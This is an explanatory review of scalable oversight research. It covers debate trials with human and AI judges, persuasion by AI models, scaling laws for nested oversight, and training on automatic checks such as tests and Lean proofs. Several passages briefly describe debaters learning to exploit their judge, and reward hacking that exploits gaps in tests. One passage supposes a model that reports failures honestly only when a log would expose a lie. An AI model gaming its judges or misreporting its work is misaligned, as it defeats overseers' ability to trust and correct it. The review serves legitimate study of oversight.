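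Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

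In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished about nine points ahead, a lead that chance could explain in groups of this size.

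After the debate, some participants answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

People in these trials became more accurate, not only more confident, and their confident verdicts were right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from two of their experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75% among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Developers could use only the confident verdicts, but in this case they would have had to discard 72% of all verdicts.

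Combining judges' votes helped more than having judges discuss the question. In a reanalysis that grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy went from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. In another experiment, small groups discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting would not correct a misconception that all the judges still shared after the debate.

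Help from an AI can cause mistakes if people rely on it too heavily. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgments with access to an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. It describes how difficult it is to give these people useful extra help. An evaluator who has already seen a plausible answer may look for reasons to accept it.

### AI models as judges

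Developers also use AI models as judges, which makes these models teachers with their own gaps and consistent errors. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, most of which could already answer most of the questions correctly.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
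| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Models that start above 90% have little to gain, so the comparison with people is not entirely fair. But Gemma's accuracy fell from nearly 75% on its own to no better than chance after a debate, which shows that debate can lead a weak judge away from answers it would have gotten right alone.

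Adding more AI judges did not help much either. Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to hold a true or a false general belief, then let panels deliberate. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and only 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies of one model share weaknesses, just as a group of evaluators can share a misconception. Panels of seven judges with varied personas, drawn from five different models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation.

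Even so, developers can train models with AI judges and debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a weak judge's verdicts as rewards and shows the judge a critic's argument along with the proposed answer. Carro and colleagues mention two other studies from 2026. In one, training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing what developers want) than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. In the other, training with a weaker judge made models better at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

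In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research, which can't be scored as easily as mathematical answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with the other pair's scores.

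Researchers' first impressions agreed only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% on preferences the researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 out of 92. Guessing would match about 46, give or take 5. Nearly every other model was within the range of chance, including some that did very well on other benchmarks. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it seems to have been right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

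With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell which models judge best. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

*TASTE* measures agreement with expert researchers, not whether the research would succeed, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points when it disagreed with them. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models did little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time.

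An AI judge's verdicts can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise research proposals with unsound methods. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved all of the sound ones. With a prompt that told it to be aggressive, it caught 55.6% but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. Because the judge accepted nearly everything under the standard prompt, a learner trained on those verdicts would have learned almost nothing about sound methods.

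### When the gap in ability grows

All these trials compare one judge with one kind of debater. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the success of oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about 91% against the weaker player.

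Engels and colleagues used AI models of different strengths as overseers and opponents in four games. They then calculated how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. With the best number of steps, oversight across a gap of 400 points succeeded this often:

| Game | Success rate |
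|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success became even rarer when the systems being overseen were stronger overall. Debate did far better than the other games, but its overseers failed almost half the time, which is too often for developers to rely on them.

More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a single step of 400 points succeeds 40% of the time. If a step of 200 points succeeds 80% of the time, two in a row succeed 64% of the time, which is better than one big step. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, two in a row succeed 36% of the time, which is worse. The chains of learners in the bootstrapping experiments had a similar problem, since each learner could inherit its teacher's mistakes.

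The figures come from games with a clear winner and from extrapolated curves, so they do not predict how often people would fail to oversee a real system. But they suggest that a trial like Carro's, with one debater model and one group of people, can provide little evidence of what would happen with much stronger debaters.

### Persuasive models and human judges

A stronger debater may be better at explaining the truth, or just better at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions 8.3 points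 more than a chat on another topic did. AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The models' advantage came largely from how much they wrote. They sent about 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to a human debater's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters.

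The results on accuracy are more worrying for an evaluator. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones.

These people heard only one side and gave opinions on policy, rather than working as evaluators who had to decide which of two statements was true. This was closer to consultancy than to debate, and consultancy did not make judges more accurate in Carro's trial either. Persuasive skill seems to do less harm when judges hear both sides. In the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Michael and colleagues found that more skilled debaters made debate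 work better and consultancy work worse.

Even in a debate, a model that makes 37 claims forces its opponent to spend its turns refuting them, and a judge may count any unanswered claim as true. Short turns like those in Carro's trial limit this tactic, but they also limit how complicated a fault an honest critic can explain. The debaters in that trial were also ordinary models following instructions. Models trained for a long time to win over particular judges would have many more chances to discover what misleads those judges, as Wen and colleagues' story experiments suggest of a single persuader.

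Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to help developers, because they record an evaluator's verdict straight after the argument. A learner would therefore train on a judgement that the evaluator might no longer make a few months later.

Persuasion is harder to guard against when the question is about values. Suppose two models debate whether the billing system should renew a leap-day subscription on 28 February or on 1 March. The models can show the evaluator which customers would lose a day and how often, which may help the evaluator reach a view they would still hold on reflection. But no fact the evaluator could look up settles which date is right. If a model changes what the evaluator prefers, the evaluator may sincerely hold the new view,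 and the developers have no separate record of the right answer to compare it with.

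## Training on automatic checks instead of human judgement

If version A of the subscription program fails on 29 February, anyone can find out by running it with that date, however persuasive the argument that it works. A computer can run this test thousands of times without asking an evaluator. Developers can therefore replace the evaluator with an automatic check, such as the result of a game, a set of tests for a program, or software that verifies proofs. The learner typically gets a reward of 1 if its output passes and 0 if it fails.

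### Learning from games

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that learned by playing against a copy of itself. It scored each position with a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. Before moving, it looked several moves ahead and worked out the best score it could force. It then adjusted its weights to bring its immediate score for the position closer to this look-ahead score. After eight to ten hours of play, it was better at draughts than Samuel.

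The program could have made its two scores agree by giving every position the same score, so Samuel fixed a large weight on being ahead in pieces. The adjustments relied on his judgement of what usually leads to a win, rather than directly on who won. The program sometimes got worse during long sessions.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, trained on the results themselves. Its neural network looks at a position and gives each move a a probability pₐ, along with a prediction v of the result. A search then explores the promising moves in more depth and produces better probabilities, πₐ. When the game ends, with a result z of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, training reduces

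$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. If the network gives a move 20% and the search gives it 70%, training pulls the network towards 70%, and the next search starts from there. The search is in effect a teacher slightly better than the learner, and it improves whenever the learner does.

AlphaZero started with random moves and no human games, and in less than a day and a half it overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. People often cite it as evidence that AI won't slow down after reaching human skill just because it has nobody left to learn from. It does show this for Go, where a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won each one, but there are no such rules for training a model to run a company.

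### From games to programs and proofs

A language model can learn from automatic checks by attempting the same problem several times. A common method turns the rewards for a group of attempts into

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempt i more likely if Âᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight programs pass their tests, Âᵢ is 1.73 for each of those two and −0.58 for each of the others. Nobody has to know how to write a working program or understand why these two work.

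*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers obtain such rewards. DeepSeek-R1's developers checked its answers to maths problems against known answers and ran its programs on tests. A system called RLEF shows the learner how its program did on public tests and lets it revise the program, but the reward depends on hidden tests. A program that merely stored the answers to the public tests would fail the hidden ones.

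To check proofs, developers use Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean began as a tool for human mathematicians, but AI systems that can write code can now use it too, as The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* explains.

### What recent results reveal about training

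Models from two Chinese companies each scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to a July AFP report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). One of the companies, Xiaohongshu, sent its model's solutions to the Olympiad's organisers for grading.

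An OpenAI system also produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain why the committee withheld the material while checking it.

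OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results for which an AI system generated the arguments and staff helped to formalise them in Lean. Lean certifies the finished proofs, but this is not evidence that similar checks supplied rewards when the system was trained.

The evidence about training is clearer for several specialised provers. According to Yang and colleagues, Kimina Prover's reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks a hard theorem into smaller goals, and its developers reward it both for producing a proof that Lean accepts and for keeping the proof's structure in line with those goals. But DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary language, learns from another model's judgement of whether a proof is correct, complete and rigorous. Strong results in mathematics can therefore come from training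 that still relies on human standards.

### What people still have to decide

Suppose developers train a learner to write the subscription program and test each attempt on 100 dates chosen at random from a four-year cycle. Version A fails on only one of the 1,461 days, so the tests have a 93% chance of missing the fault. Even 1,000 random dates would miss it half the time, whereas someone who thinks of leap years could find it with one test.

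Suppose that five of eight attempts resemble version A, one resembles version B, which works, and two fail. If the tests leave out 29 February, all six passing programs get 0.58, so training does not favour B over A. If the tests include that date, B gets 2.65 and every other attempt gets −0.38. Training then favours handling leap years, because a person thought to test for them.

The program may still fail its purpose. Suppose the company lets customers pause their subscriptions, and one customer with 12 calendar days left has paused for ten days. The program returns 12, but the company owes the customer 22 days. If the test writer forgot about pauses, the program passes every test. No amount of computing will reveal the mistake, because the calendar doesn't show what the company promised.

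The same problem arises in advanced mathematics. Douglas and colleagues say a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, would also have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. OpenAI's original formal statement was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

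### Errors that appear as people step back

Yang and colleagues sort sources of supervision into five levels by what people must keep supplying during training. Each step away from direct human judgement adds new ways for training to go wrong.

| Level | Where supervision comes from | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People supply an answer, a verdict or tests for every task | Wrong labels and incomplete tests |
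| L1 | A reward model or AI judge applies human criteria to many outputs | The judge misrepresents those criteria, for example by favouring long answers |
| L2 | Rewards come from the model's own confidence or agreement, stored references, or results in an environment | Training reinforces the model's mistakes or exploits gaps in a test |
| L3 | The system also generates or finds its own tasks and environments | Tasks are invalid, repetitive, or too easy or hard, and simulations are inaccurate |
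| L4 | Tasks, rewards and the learner all change together, while people set aims and limits and carry out audits | The parts come to agree with one another but not with reality |

The levels do not measure how capable a model is. Supervision is still at L0 if people have to write a new answer key or set of tests for every task, even if a computer does the marking. The rules of a game are a more independent source of reward because they can score any number of new games.

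Some methods at L2 ask the learner the same question many times and reward the most common answer. If three of ten attempts give the right answer and five give the same wrong one, training makes the wrong answer more common. Models trained this way can improve at first and then collapse.

At L3, one model may invent problems for another to solve. Absolute Zero does this with programming tasks and uses Python to check the answers. To keep the problems at a useful difficulty, developers can reward the model that invents them by

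$$p\,(1-p)$$

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is 0.25 if half of them succeed, 0.09 if 90% do, and zero if all or none do. But a yes-or-no question that the solver can only guess would also earn about 0.25, so the formula does not guarantee that solving the problems teaches anything useful.

When a checker learns from its own judgements, its mistakes can accumulate. Yang and colleagues describe a system called SPELL in which a checker trained only on its own majority votes drifted until it accepted every answer. The developers limited the drift by testing the checker on questions whose answers a fixed rule could verify.

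### Whether automatic checks teach new abilities

A check can reward only what the learner tries. Yang and colleagues cite research that found that training on automatic checks can make success more frequent while narrowing the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, using an unusual method. In 256 attempts, it would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training on easier problems makes the model stop using that method, it may never solve the hard problem again.

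By contrast, ProRL, which trained models for longer, reported lasting gains on some difficult programming tasks, though progress stopped on others. Longer training can make a rare success common enough for the model to build on. But in some set-ups even random rewards improved performance, partly because of what the models had already learned. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the model learned something new from the check.

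AlphaZero's search kept finding moves that its network would seldom have chosen, which helped it improve beyond its starting point. The Yang–Mills proof, however, rests on earlier human work, which Douglas and colleagues say it does not properly credit. Building on that work doesn't make the result less impressive, but it is a different kind of achievement from learning Go without any human games.

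### Tasks with no reliable check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with mathematics. Proving that Yang–Mills theory exists is harder than writing an acceptable research paper, but Lean can check every step of the proof. Still, the rejected papers don't show that a lack of automatic rewards caused the failure, because the agents may also have struggled to choose a good question or keep a long project on course.

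Skills learned from automatic checks might carry over to work that nobody can check. Yang and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on sample answers did. But learned reasoning helped much less with general questions than with verifiable ones.

Developers can also make part of an open-ended task checkable. One method turns an instruction into a checklist, then uses a program to check some items and an AI judge to check others. For example, a program can confirm that a report has fewer than 500 words, while the judge decides whether it is clear. The model gets no reward for anything missing from the checklist, so people still have to know what makes a good report.

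### Whether values can be checked

Automatic checks can detect a crash, but they cannot determine whether a subscription that began on 29 February should renew on 28 February or 1 March, because the code can run without errors under either rule.

Developers can automate checks that an agent followed particular rules, such as staying within its budget, deleting no files and reporting a failed test as failed. These checks enforce decisions people have already made, and training on them may not teach a model the value behind each rule. For example, a model that reports failures honestly only when a log would expose a lie would pass every check that uses the log.

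Rewarding outcomes does not avoid the problem. A company could reward an assistant whenever a customer renews, but customers may renew because they like the service or because cancelling is difficult, and the assistant gets the same reward either way.

In *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that people will still have to specify the aim, however fast computers become. Makrehchi imagines a small set of items with trusted labels and a large set with none. A computer tries every possible labelling of the large set, trains a model on each, and keeps the labelling whose model does best on the trusted items. A large set of 100 yes-or-no items has about 10³⁰ possible labellings, and a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

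This calculation assumes that no labelling is more plausible than another at the start. A pretrained language model already assigns much higher probability to some combinations of answers than to others, so it may need far less searching. But Makrehchi also argues that labels express what people intend. Even a computer that could try every labelling would need the trusted labels to identify the one people wanted.

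The opposing view is that models have already learned people's aims from what people have written, so training only has to draw them out. Internal coherence maximization gives this view some support because it produced a moral reward model without human labels, but the same method could not discover an imaginary reader's taste for poems about the sun. Elicitation may spare people from stating widely shared values, but they still have to state particular preferences, such as a company's wish for renewals on 1 March.

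Like *TASTE*, the test of that reward model used human judgements as the correct answers, so it would have counted any improvement on them as a mistake.
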